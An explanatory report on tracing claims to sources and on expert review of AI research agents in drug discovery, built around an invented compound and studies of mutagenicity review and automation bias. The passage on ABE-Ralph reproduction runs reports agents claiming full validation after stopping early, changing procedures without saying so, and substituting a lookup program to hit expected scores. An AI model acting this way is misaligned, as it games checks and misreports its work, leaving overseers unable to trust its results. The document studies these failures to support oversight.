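Biologists were labelling evidence long before language models existed. The Gene Ontology, a public database of what genes do, gives each annotation an evidence code. "Inferred from direct assay" means somebody ran an experiment on the gene's product. "Inferred from sequence or structural similarity" means a curator reasoned from a related gene. "Inferred from electronic annotation" means software made the annotation and no curator reviewed it individually. A researcher who wants only experimental evidence can filter out the rest. Even the code for a direct assay contains the word "inferred", which seems reasonable because measurements also depend heavily on modelling.

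PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can describe the history of any piece of data. It does so using entities (such as datasets), activities that use and produce entities, and agents (the people or software responsible). In the invented example, the plate readings and compound 17's IC50 are entities, the curve fit that produced the IC50 from the readings is an activity, and the analyst who ran the fit is the agent.

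*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research agents need more than a PROV record. Such a record can show that an agent opened a paper before writing a sentence, but a reader also needs to know whether the paper supports the sentence, contradicts it or only mentions the same compound. *From Fluent to Verifiable* therefore calls for linking each key claim to specific evidence. The links should record how the evidence bears on the claim, keep contradictions visible and take little effort to check.

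### Rules for tracing a claim

Luechtefeld and Hartung give the most complete set of rules, written for AI systems that review toxicology studies. Their approach comes from evidence-based medicine, in which reviewers decide on the question and the search method before reading the studies so they can't choose studies to suit a conclusion.

The main rule of provenance-preserving designs is that every extracted fact, especially every number, must link to an exact span in its source. A reader can check a link to one table cell in seconds, instead of searching a cited 12-page paper for the value. Other software can also follow the link.

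If a paper doesn't give a value, the system has to write "not reported". A blank field could mean either that the paper doesn't give the value or that the software missed it. A value supplied by the system would be worse, because it would look the same as the values taken from papers.

The system must also label each step between the source and the final sentence. Suppose a paper gives an IC50 of 0.04 µM. Copying that number is extraction, converting it to 40 nM is normalisation, and calling the compound "potent" is interpretation. With these steps labelled, a reader who disagrees with "potent" can go back to the number.

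Every run needs a record of the exact model, prompt, document collection, search settings and extraction form. Without one, a team that repeats the review and gets a different answer can't tell whether the evidence changed or only the software did.

Finally, the system should show conflicting sources side by side without resolving the conflict. If one laboratory reports 40 nM and another 400 nM, an average on the log scale would be about 126 nM, which neither laboratory measured. The disagreement may be the most useful information in the file, because it could mean that the two assays tested different forms of the protein.

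### The nine agents of the Evidence-based Agent Stack

Luechtefeld and Hartung turn these rules into a design called the Evidence-based Agent Stack, which divides a review among nine agents with narrow tasks. An agent can start only when the work it depends on meets conditions that people set in advance.

| Agent | Task | Record it has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Turns the question into fixed criteria before screening begins | Locked protocol, log of any deviations |
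| Retrieval | Searches only document collections chosen beforehand | Queries, dates, passages with stable identifiers |
| Screening | Includes or excludes each study | Reason for every exclusion, list of conflicts |
| Extraction | Copies values into fixed fields and marks absent ones | Source link for each field, log of unit conversions |
| Risk of bias | Judges whether a study's design could have distorted its result | Reason and passage behind each judgement |
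| Synthesis | Pools results if the studies are similar enough, otherwise describes them | Statistical model, findings kept apart from inferences |
| Mechanism | Draws a diagram of causes and effects | Evidence for each arrow, assumptions, alternative diagrams |
| Uncertainty | Carries the studies' limitations through to the conclusion | Register of uncertainties |
| Evidence to decision | Turns the graded evidence into a recommendation | Trade-offs considered, record of dissent |

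For the warning that compound 17 may disturb the heart's rhythm, the protocol agent would first set the question, such as whether compound 17 or its close relatives block hERG. The retrieval and screening agents would find the paper on compound 9 and log the papers they rejected. The extraction agent would copy compound 9's result and enter "not reported" for compound 17. The synthesis or mechanism agent would then extend the result to compound 17, and would have to label this step as an inference and state the assumption behind it. The last agent could then recommend a hERG test.

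The exclusion log improves on ordinary citations, which show the studies a writer used but not those the writer found and ignored. Research agents often gather results they never use, and a log with a reason for each exclusion would at least make those omissions visible.

Luechtefeld and Hartung also provide a checklist of 14 pass-or-fail controls. For example, at least 95% of extracted numbers must link to a source span, and the record of software versions must be complete. Software can check most of these controls automatically, but for the links it would check only that they exist, so a system that linked every number to the wrong row of the right table would pass. One control is a quality check on a random sample of the extracted data, but it has no pass mark.

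The paper is a perspective article and reports no trial of the stack. Luechtefeld and Hartung disclose that Luechtefeld founded and runs Insilica, which sells systems of this kind, and that Hartung is a minor shareholder and paid adviser whose pay partly depends on sales. Most of the rules come from established practice in systematic reviews, so these commercial interests are a poor reason to reject them, but someone else should test the stack.

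### Compound 17 as claim records

Under these rules, the summary of compound 17 becomes a set of claim records. The details below are as invented as the compound.

| Claim | Type | Source span | Method | Transformation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compound 17 inhibits kinase K with an IC50 of 40 nM | Observation | Assay database, rows for runs 1 to 3 | Enzyme assay, with doses on both sides of the IC50 | Curve fitted to each run, median taken | Runs gave 25, 40 and 60 nM |
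| 2. Its IC50 against the resistant mutant is about 90 nM | Inference | Prediction program's output file, line for compound 17 | Named version of the program | Converted from pIC50 to nM | 90% range of 14 to 560 nM, if the compound resembles the calibration set |
| 3. Compound 9 blocks hERG | Observation | One sentence in the results of a published paper | Electrical recording from cells | Copied from the text | Error not reported |
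| 4. Compound 17 may block hERG | Inference | Claim 3 | Comparison of the two structures | Extended from compound 9 to compound 17 | No estimate |
| 5. Toxicity of compound 17 in liver cells | Not reported | No matching row in the assay database | – | – | – |
| 6. Compound 17 is worth advancing if the mutant and hERG tests come out well | Synthesis statement | Claims 1, 2 and 4 | Judgement of benefits and costs | Combined | Depends on both tests |

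The two potency claims no longer look alike. Claim 5 prevents a different error by explicitly marking a gap where a model drafting a report from these records might otherwise invent a reassuring result.

The records also show which claims depend on others. If the mutant assay gives 900 nM, software can find every claim that depends on claim 2 and flag the recommendation. With an ordinary document, someone would have to remember which sentences to change. If a contractor measures 200 nM against kinase K, the team adds a record and leaves claim 1 unchanged.

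The entries in the confidence column measure different things. Claim 1 has a spread over repeated runs, claim 2 has a range that holds only for familiar chemistry, and claim 4 has no estimate. Replacing these entries with "high", "medium" and "low" would make the table tidier but discard most of what a chemist needs to know.

### Links to code, patient data and experiments

The research system Kosmos links each statement to a paper or a code notebook, which is much coarser than linking to a source span. Mitchener and colleagues report that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code in 166 analysis tasks. If each task produces one notebook, a reader who follows a link to one has to search about 250 lines of code for the relevant ones. The experts who judged the statements worked without these links, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often a link leads to a source that supports the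 statement.

The Text-to-Target framework, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Omics Data Analysis with Large Language Models*, separates evidence in the literature from patient measurements. Language models collect possible drug targets from biomedical text, and a separate analysis looks for genes whose activity differs in patient data. The software then sorts the candidates into three classes: those supported by both methods, those found only in the literature, and those found only by a network analysis. A biologist can therefore see whether a target has any support in the patient data or only in the literature.

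Xu and colleagues tested the framework on pancreatic cancer, where it produced 75 candidate genes and 23 treatment strategies, and on Alzheimer's disease, where it produced 34 genes and 14 strategies. Data from experiments that disable genes one at a time gave statistically significant support to the candidates in both diseases. Every final strategy could be traced to the pool of candidates. These results suggest that the framework finds plausible targets, but they don't show that the labels are the reason or that the literature behind each candidate is reliable.

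Other designs separate evidence in a similar way. In *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026), a model interprets changes in the shape of stained cells. Its prompt gives separate identifiers to the observed changes, similar cells in a public database, passages from papers and known biological pathways. Software can then check whether each identifier in the model's answer was in the prompt. *BioHarness* (2026) searches abstracts first and queries structured databases when a question needs a biological measurement.

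*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ABE-Ralph, software for reproducing published research, mainly in machine learning. It links each claim to the experiment that must test it. Before an agent writes code, the software writes a contract listing the paper's claims, the method's required parts, the dataset, the comparisons and the measures of success. Afterwards it checks whether the numbers match the paper's, whether the procedure tests the claim, and whether the code contains the required parts.

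A drug company could write such a contract for the mutant assay. It might require at least eight concentrations, three runs and a control compound. An agent with data from only four low concentrations then could not report compound 17 as inactive against the mutant.

Of the 30 reproduction runs, 93% ran to completion reliably, but only 13 were free of lapses. The most common lapse, in 16 runs, was stopping early while claiming a full validation. In six runs, the agent changed the procedure without reporting it, for example by training less. In one run, the text-generating part of the method failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up matching text. This produced the expected scores without any training.

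Yu and colleagues also gave the same specifications to the coding agent Claude Code in its instructions. It scored 51.0 out of 100 on their composite measure, against 58.8 for ABE-Ralph. This is modest evidence that enforcing a rule works better than stating it. When they switched off the checks one at a time, removing the numerical comparison lowered the score by only 0.7 points, while removing the check on the procedure's logic lowered it by 5.5. That fits the finding that searching for a number is a poor way to catch misattribution.

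*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, by Bertl and Sinno (2026), proposes a design for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. Each prediction would come with a chain linking the drug to its target, then to a biological pathway, a symptom and a clinical outcome. Each step would list its source database, type of evidence, supporting papers and whether a curator has checked it. The signalling networks that language models wrote from lists of genes lacked this information.

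| Design | What it links | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based Agent Stack | Each extracted fact to a source span | None, a proposal |
| Bertl and Sinno's evidence chains | Each step from drug to outcome to a database, evidence type and paper | None, a proposal |
| Kosmos | Each statement to a notebook or paper | Experts judged 102 statements without using the links |
| Text-to-Target | Each strategy to candidate genes, sorted by type of evidence | Two diseases, with candidates compared against gene-disabling experiments |
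| ABE-Ralph | Each claim to the experiment that must test it | 30 reproduction runs |

None of these tests measured how often a link leads to a source that supports the claim.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

The best measurement comes from other systems. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) work as agents, answering open biomedical questions with access to ten research databases. Jeong then audited 4,863 of their citations and found that only about 0.7% were to papers or trials that didn't exist. For each real source, a language model read the title and abstract and judged whether they supported the claim.

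| Model | Real citations judged | Support the claim | Partly support it | Do not support it | Do not support it, according to a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

One model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against COVID-19. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial, but its citation led to an eye study that does not mention a vaccine. Like the misattributed numbers in research agents' papers, this citation would pass a check that only confirms the source exists.

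For drug development, citations that partly support a claim may matter more than the ones Jeong stresses, which don't support it at all. For example, the paper on compound 9 partly supports the warning about compound 17, and a reader who opens it could easily miss that it covers a different compound.

These rates depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, found fewer unsupporting papers than GLM-5.1, the main one. In a preliminary check, people without expert training also flagged fewer, and they agreed only modestly with the models. Reading the full text of 149 sources instead of their abstracts gave almost the same rate of unsupporting papers, 16.1%. The rate for the partial category is the least certain, because Jeong also reports it as 28.1%.

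Commercial systems may do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On a harder test it describes, drawn from real users' requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring, so the gap between their results is weak evidence about progress.

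Links between claims and their sources can be lost when a report is revised. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) studied research agents revising their own reports and found that OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations. A company that checks the links in a first draft would need to check them again after each revision.

Provenance-preserving designs make the link between an answer and its source precise enough for software to test. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) had models classify cancer trials and back each answer with a word-for-word quote from the abstract. A program can instantly confirm that the quote exists. Deciding whether the quote supports the answer still takes judgement, but a reviewer can do this quickly because there is only one sentence to read.

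### Right answers that the document does not support

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), a related study, tested one of the nine roles in the Evidence-based Agent Stack. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assessed the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. Each model read a trial report, answered a standard set of questions about the trial's conduct and explained its answers. For each answer, software then searched the same report for the five passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and the model's reply. GPT-5 read those passages and decided whether they supported the answer.

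The passages supported only 60% to 65% of the answers, yet the models often agreed with the human reviewers. On a simplified scale, GPT-5 matched the reviewers' overall verdict in every trial, although the passages supported only about 63% of its answers there. The abstract gives a simplified accuracy of 90% to 98% across types of bias, but the detailed results are lower for missing data and outcome measurement, at 78% to 83%.

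Liang and colleagues count the remaining 35% or so as hallucinations, which is probably too harsh. The models didn't choose the passages used to check their answers, so an answer could fail because the search missed the right one. Support rose substantially as the number of passages given to the judge increased from one to three to five, and nobody tested more than five, which is about two pages of text. Some answers also concern things that a report leaves out, such as how the researchers concealed which treatment came next, and no passage can show that something is missing from the report.

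Part of the gap seems to come from the models, though. When GPT-5 had to answer with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, while the search worked about as well as before. The safest conclusion is that agreement with experts doesn't establish that the document supports an answer, so a system should report agreement and support separately. The check took between 50 and 158 seconds per trial, and Liang and colleagues suggest sending only the unsupported answers to an expert.

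The results also bear on whether a model could do the risk-of-bias agent's job alone. GPT-5's answers on the full scale exactly matched the reviewers' 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of bias. This is consistent with Luechtefeld and Hartung's view that models should draft these judgements and people should make them.

### Citations added after the answer

A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't use the cited paper to produce it. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2023) used a system designed to add citations after the analysis was written. GPT-4 received a list of genes and wrote an analysis of what they do together. The software then searched for publications on each paragraph and asked the model whether their abstracts supported any of the paragraph's statements. If an abstract supported even one statement, the software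 cited the paper as a reference for the paragraph.

The procedure is transparent and can point readers to useful sources, but it searches for sources that agree with the claim. Suppose a model writes from memory that inhibitors of kinase K rarely harm the liver. A search for support might find one paper that agrees and pass over two that don't. The sentence would then have a real, relevant and accurate citation, and a reader would assume that the model had weighed the literature.

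It is unclear how often this happens without anyone designing it, but models can answer without their sources. In Jeong's study, DeepSeek-V4 answered 31% of one large set of questions without using any database, so any citation in those answers came from memory. GPT-5.5 solved 59.6% of the hardest questions with the databases and 55.6% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of its success evidently didn't depend on what it looked up.

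Luechtefeld and Hartung argue that a system should retrieve passages first and let the model write only from them. This is the right order, but models can still use their memory, as they did in the tests where the supplied text contradicted what they had memorised. For numbers, a stricter solution is to have software copy the value from the source span, so that the model never generates it.

For other claims, a tester can remove the cited document and run the system again. If the system makes the same claim but cites a different document, the first document wasn't the reason for the claim.

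### Conclusions that have no single source

No document contains the recommendation to advance compound 17, so it has no source span. A record can at most list the claims the recommendation combines. A reviewer can then check each claim, but the conclusion may be wrong even if every claim is true. Nobody disputed the percentages in Kosmos's statement about fats in the brains of cooled mice, for example, and the problem was the conclusion drawn from them.

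The stack is designed so that a reviewer can inspect its reasoning. The synthesis agent lists its assumptions, and the mechanism agent must link evidence to every arrow in its diagram and offer alternative diagrams. Bertl and Sinno propose adding an uncertainty to each step and testing whether the explanation still holds when software removes the steps with the weakest evidence.

Stating the uncertainty of each step is useful because errors add up along a chain, as they did in the signalling networks. If four independent steps are each 90% likely to be right, the whole chain is only about 66% likely to be right, and a reader who checks the citations one by one might never notice.

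These proposals let a reviewer see where they disagree, but they can't settle whether potency in an enzyme assay justifies the cost of an animal study. That depends partly on what the company values. Luechtefeld and Hartung accept this and make the recommendation a separate step that records the trade-offs and any dissent.

### Sources that nobody can reproduce

A perfect provenance record can also lead to a wrong result. *Detecting Citation Veneer* (Harada, 2026) has a separate label for answers that are supported by evidence but clinically incorrect. In a BioSpace opinion article, a medicinal chemist who also works on machine learning argues that irreproducible results in the literature are one of the two main obstacles to using AI models in drug discovery. The chemist adds that these results are hard to spot because people usually discover the problem only after long scientific work, even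 when the original researchers did nothing wrong. The article gives no replication rates, so it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

The other obstacle in the BioSpace article is that the same chemical change can have different effects in different families of compounds. This matters for claim 4 because, even if another laboratory confirmed that compound 9 blocks hERG, the difference between compounds 9 and 17 might remove the effect.

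The risk-of-bias agent is the stack's main defence against unreliable studies. It can catch a trial without proper randomisation or an animal study without a control group. It would probably miss a mislabelled batch of cells or a chance result in a well-designed experiment, because neither problem would show in the paper. A team could add a field to each claim record showing whether an independent laboratory has repeated the result, but for most published IC50 values the entry would probably be "not reported".

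Good records help more once somebody discovers the failure. If another group can't reproduce the finding on compound 9, a company with claim records can list every conclusion that depends on it. Luechtefeld and Hartung go a step further with a "companion agent", an idea from earlier work on validating AI methods. The agent would look for new data, test old conclusions against it and alert people who had relied on them. This too is only a proposal, and it could help only if the group that failed to repeat the experiment published that result.

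## How much can expert review catch?

Complete claim records speed up checking, but a qualified person still has to read them and judge the claims. Toxicologists have reviewed computer predictions of whether impurities are mutagenic for over a decade, and their reviews correct many false alarms and some dangerous misses. In experiments, however, many doctors accepted wrong answers from a machine. A research agent also produces far more than anyone can check in full, so a company has to choose what to review and how.

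### Four jobs called "review"

In *expert review*, a qualified person checks a model's output and documents the check before anyone relies on the output. The term covers four jobs that need different skills.

| Job | Example from compound 17 | Knowledge needed | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a fact against its source | Does the assay database give 40 nM for this compound and this enzyme? | Little, if the claim links to the exact row | Most of the lookup |
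| Redo an analysis | Refit the curves from the plate readings | Enough to judge outliers and plateaus | Rerun the original code |
| Judge an interpretation | Does compound 9's effect on hERG tell us anything about compound 17? | A great deal of chemistry and pharmacology | Suggest other explanations |
| Take responsibility | Approve the money for the next study | An understanding of the consequences, and the authority to refuse | Record who decided and why |

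Reviewers have to make the analytical choices again to find out whether an agent's analysis was sound, because rerunning its code confirms only that the code produces the reported number.

If a company records all four jobs as "reviewed", a document can be signed without anyone qualified having judged its interpretation of the data. For example, a medical writer can confirm that a report gives a value of 40 nM without knowing whether a result for compound 9 applies to compound 17.

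### Two predictions in place of a test

The best precedent comes from impurities, the traces of other chemicals that remain in a drug after manufacture. Some are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and could cause cancer. The standard check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to the chemical and counts mutations. But chemists often can't isolate enough of an impurity to test it.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules, therefore allows predictions in its M7 guideline of 2014. According to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025), M7 was the first international guideline to formally endorse such predictions as alternatives to biological tests in assessing risks to human health.

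The text on the website of Japan's regulator, PMDA, sets out the procedure. The company first searches for existing test data. If it finds none, it runs two programs that predict the Ames result from the impurity's structure. One applies expert-written rules that list chemical groups known to react with DNA (structural alerts). The other is a statistical model trained on compounds with known Ames results. If neither program raises an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing.

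If there is a relevant alert, the company can keep the impurity below a safe limit, usually 1.5 µg a day for long-term treatment, or run the Ames test. A negative result from a properly conducted test overrides the prediction.

Experts review the predictions "if warranted", for instance when the programs disagree or give inconclusive results. They may also overrule a clear prediction, but must give their reasons. When the impurity is outside one program's applicability domain, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) requires further assessment. The expert can compare the impurity with similar compounds that have Ames results, check whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another validated program of the same type.

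However, expert review can't replace the programs. EMA doesn't accept an impurity as non-mutagenic only because an expert looked at its structure and saw no alert. EMA also says that even after two negative predictions, the company could consider laboratory tests if patients would take more than 1 mg of the impurity a day over a long period.

### How often does review change the prediction?

The FDA counted the changes its own experts made. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 519 impurities that the agency analysed in 2016 and 2017. *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, from the software company Lhasa Limited, summarises a later FDA study of 1,002 impurities.

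| Effect of expert review | 519 impurities | 1,002 impurities |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the prediction, all impurities | 13% | 26% |
| Changed positive to negative, share of positives | 4.2% | 24% |
| Changed negative to positive, share of negatives | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Settled an unclear prediction, share of unclear ones | 72% | 91% |

The experts in both studies cleared suspected mutagens more readily than they raised new suspicions. That makes sense when an alert from either program counts as positive, because this rule produces many false alarms. The two studies may have combined the programs' results differently, which could explain some of the gap between 4.2% and 24%.

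These percentages don't show whether the experts were right, because companies mainly use predictions for impurities that nobody has tested. *In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential* (Harvey, Kenyon and colleagues, 2012) addresses that question with a survey of eight companies. When software alone predicted that a compound was non-mutagenic, it was correct 94% of the time. With human interpretation, such predictions were correct 99% of the time.

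This is a large improvement. Of every 100 compounds the software cleared, six were mutagens, and reclassifying five of them would be enough to reach 99%. Reviewers could also raise the figure by calling many harmless compounds mutagenic, and this measure wouldn't show it. The FDA's experts did the opposite, so excessive caution probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Two negative predictions are weaker evidence than the guideline's wording might suggest. Amberg and colleagues collected results for 15,886 chemicals from companies' private collections, of which about 17% were mutagenic. Of the chemicals that both programs predicted to be non-mutagenic, about 8% were mutagenic. Of those that both predicted to be mutagenic, about 60% were. The programs have improved since then, and Honma puts the average accuracy of many of them at about 85%. But an expert who reviews only conflicts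 would still miss any mutagen that both programs predicted to be non-mutagenic.

### What the expert adds

In *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (2020), Foster, Fowkes and colleagues show how reviewers reach their decisions. They reviewed compounds that workshop organisers had chosen because they were likely to be difficult for programs to classify. For 17 of these compounds, the combined programs gave five correct answers and the experts gave 11. Expert review reduced false alarms from six to three, but reduced the number of mutagens cleared by mistake only from three to two.

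All the reviewers worked for Lhasa Limited, which sells both programs, and 17 compounds are too few for reliable percentages. The individual cases are more informative. One compound contained an N-methylol group, which can release formaldehyde, a chemical that reacts with DNA. The rule-based program flagged this risk. The statistical program predicted no mutagenicity, with a confidence score that normally corresponds to about 75% accuracy. But its training examples contained no N-methylol compounds, so its prediction depended on other parts of the molecule. The experts dismissed that prediction, and the Ames test was positive.

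In another case, the experts doubted the test itself, because acid halides react with DMSO, a common laboratory solvent, to form products that cause mutations. A positive Ames result may therefore come from this reaction rather than from the impurity itself. To recognize this, a reviewer needs to know the chemistry and how the laboratory ran the test. Foster and colleagues also want reviewers to know how the body breaks down drugs, because it can turn a harmless compound into a mutagen. They accept that one person may not have all these skills.

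Software can take over some of this reasoning. Cayley, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review* that a fairly small number of standard arguments accurately resolved many of the common conflicts between the two programs. One such argument is that the mutagens behind a positive prediction all contain a reactive group that the impurity lacks. Lhasa has built these arguments into its product, so it has a commercial interest in the result. A person still needs to review novel chemistry, where no standard argument applies.

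Reviewers under M7 have advantages that they lack with most language-model output. They are checking the answer to a yes-or-no question that a known experiment can settle, and the programs show which rules or training compounds led to a prediction. No single experiment can settle the whole claim that compound 17 is worth advancing, and if a model wrote that claim from memory, the reviewer can't see which examples influenced it. Expert review therefore probably works close to its best under M7.

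### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by planting wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

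| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap between accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions may come from the correct ones helping, since the comparison doesn't include ratings made without suggestions. The experiment also deliberately included many wrong suggestions after an initial run of correct ones, so these figures aren't estimates for ordinary clinical work.

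Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of doctors using GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Each received six invented cases. One group was given error-free suggestions, and the other was given suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

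*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites evidence that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to verify. If this holds in a drug company, reviewers would be least critical of interpretations, which most need an expert. A reviewer can check an IC50 against a database row in seconds, but checking a proposed mechanism may take a week of reading.

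The same review describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a correct decision about tenfold, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the AI is right. A more accurate model would help them more but give them less practice at finding errors.

None of these experiments used a regulatory document. Regulatory writers usually have more time than a doctor with a case, and they can open the study report behind a sentence. But they also check hundreds of sentences, most of them correct, which resembles the run of ten good suggestions in the mammogram experiment. A company could measure its reviewers' detection rate by inserting known errors into a draft, such as a swapped compound number or a missing "predicted", and counting how many they find. It would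 have to list the inserted errors and remove them all afterwards.

### Do longer explanations and confidence signals help?

A longer explanation gives a reviewer more to check, but it may also be more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

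| Format | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 209 words | 65% for the first | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

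The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. The ranked list and the chain of reasoning were similar in length, yet radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the list, so length alone can't explain how much they trusted the output. A list of five may give the impression that the alternatives have already been covered, whereas a chain of reasoning gives readers particular steps to dispute.

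The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the 12.2-point advantage suggests, partly because GPT-4 was also most accurate in that format. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4's wrong answers also came from different cases, about four with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the ranked list, and some of those cases may have been more misleading. "Followed" means only that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, so it includes radiologists who made the same mistake independently.

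Expert reviewers seem to do better when they see a confidence rating from outside the model. In a June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

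The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, and the true gain could be small. But the design resembles M7, in which experts use disagreement between two different programs to decide where to look. It also shares M7's weakness, because if all the models make the same error, a green light could make that error more convincing.

The doctors saw how confident other models were in ChatGPT's answer, but the trial didn't vary how confident ChatGPT itself sounded. *Augmentation or erosion* says fluent, assured wording could plausibly increase automation bias, but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested this directly. Stated confidence ranked errors poorly in predictions for molecules, so a company has little reason to show reviewers a model's own percentage until it has checked that figure against past results.

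### 707 hours for one run

Even a reviewer who resists automation bias may run out of time. An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers, on top of its 42,000 lines of code and 166 analyses. To estimate how much human work this replaces, Mitchener and colleagues allow 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis:

1,500 × 0.25 hours = 375 hours

166 × 2 hours = 332 hours

The total is 707 hours, or about four months at an assumed 174 working hours a month. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated about six months for a full run. A company that repeated all the work would get a second opinion but save no time.

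Checking only what the reports state would be quicker. The 102 statements that experts judged came from three reports, about as many reports as one run produces. At the same rates, the 55 data-analysis statements would take 110 hours to check, and the 28 literature statements would take seven if the reviewer already had the right paper for each. That is 117 hours, not counting the 19 synthesis statements. It is about a sixth of the full total, but still about three weeks of work for one person.

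A reviewer who checks only the statements in a report won't notice a contrary paper or a failed analysis that the agent left out. Records of excluded studies and unused results would help, but someone would have to read those too.

### Choosing what to check

Checking a random sample of a report's statements helps estimate the report's accuracy but corrects few of its errors. Experts found 21 of the 102 Kosmos statements to be wrong. A reviewer who checked 20 at random would expect to find about four of those errors and miss the other 17. If a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen statements from a long report and all are right, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that no more than about 10% of the report's statements are wrong.

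Reviewers should start with claims that have a fair chance of being wrong and would change a decision if they were. In the compound 17 summary, the predicted value of 90 nM against the mutant meets both conditions. A date in the background section might be just as likely to be wrong, but correcting it wouldn't affect whether the project continues.

FDA review staff already triage the predictions that companies submit in a similar way, sending questionable or poorly documented ones to in-house specialists. According to Lhasa Limited, the programs' confidence scores in the study of 1,002 impurities reliably indicated which predictions the experts would change. With language models, a missing source span or a disagreement between models may be a better trigger for expert review than stated confidence. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the claims that raised no concern, to learn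 what the triage misses.

### Repeating the analysis without seeing the answer

Blind re-analysis prevents a model's answer from influencing the reviewer's own result. The reviewer receives the question and the raw data, records a result, and only then compares it with the model's. The Kosmos evaluators were partly blinded because they couldn't see the agent's code or sources. But the agent's statement could still have influenced them, so a stricter test would hide that too.

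Comparing a model's analysis with an independent one works well for checking numbers. Kosmos received a dataset on cooled mouse brains that other scientists had analysed but not yet published. Nine of its top 15 metabolites matched theirs, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. But both analyses used the same dataset, which had no measurements over time, so comparing them could not make up for that gap.

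Re-analysis is harder to interpret when there are many defensible ways to analyse the data. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents analysed the same US health survey with opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded, even though they were limited to defensible methods.

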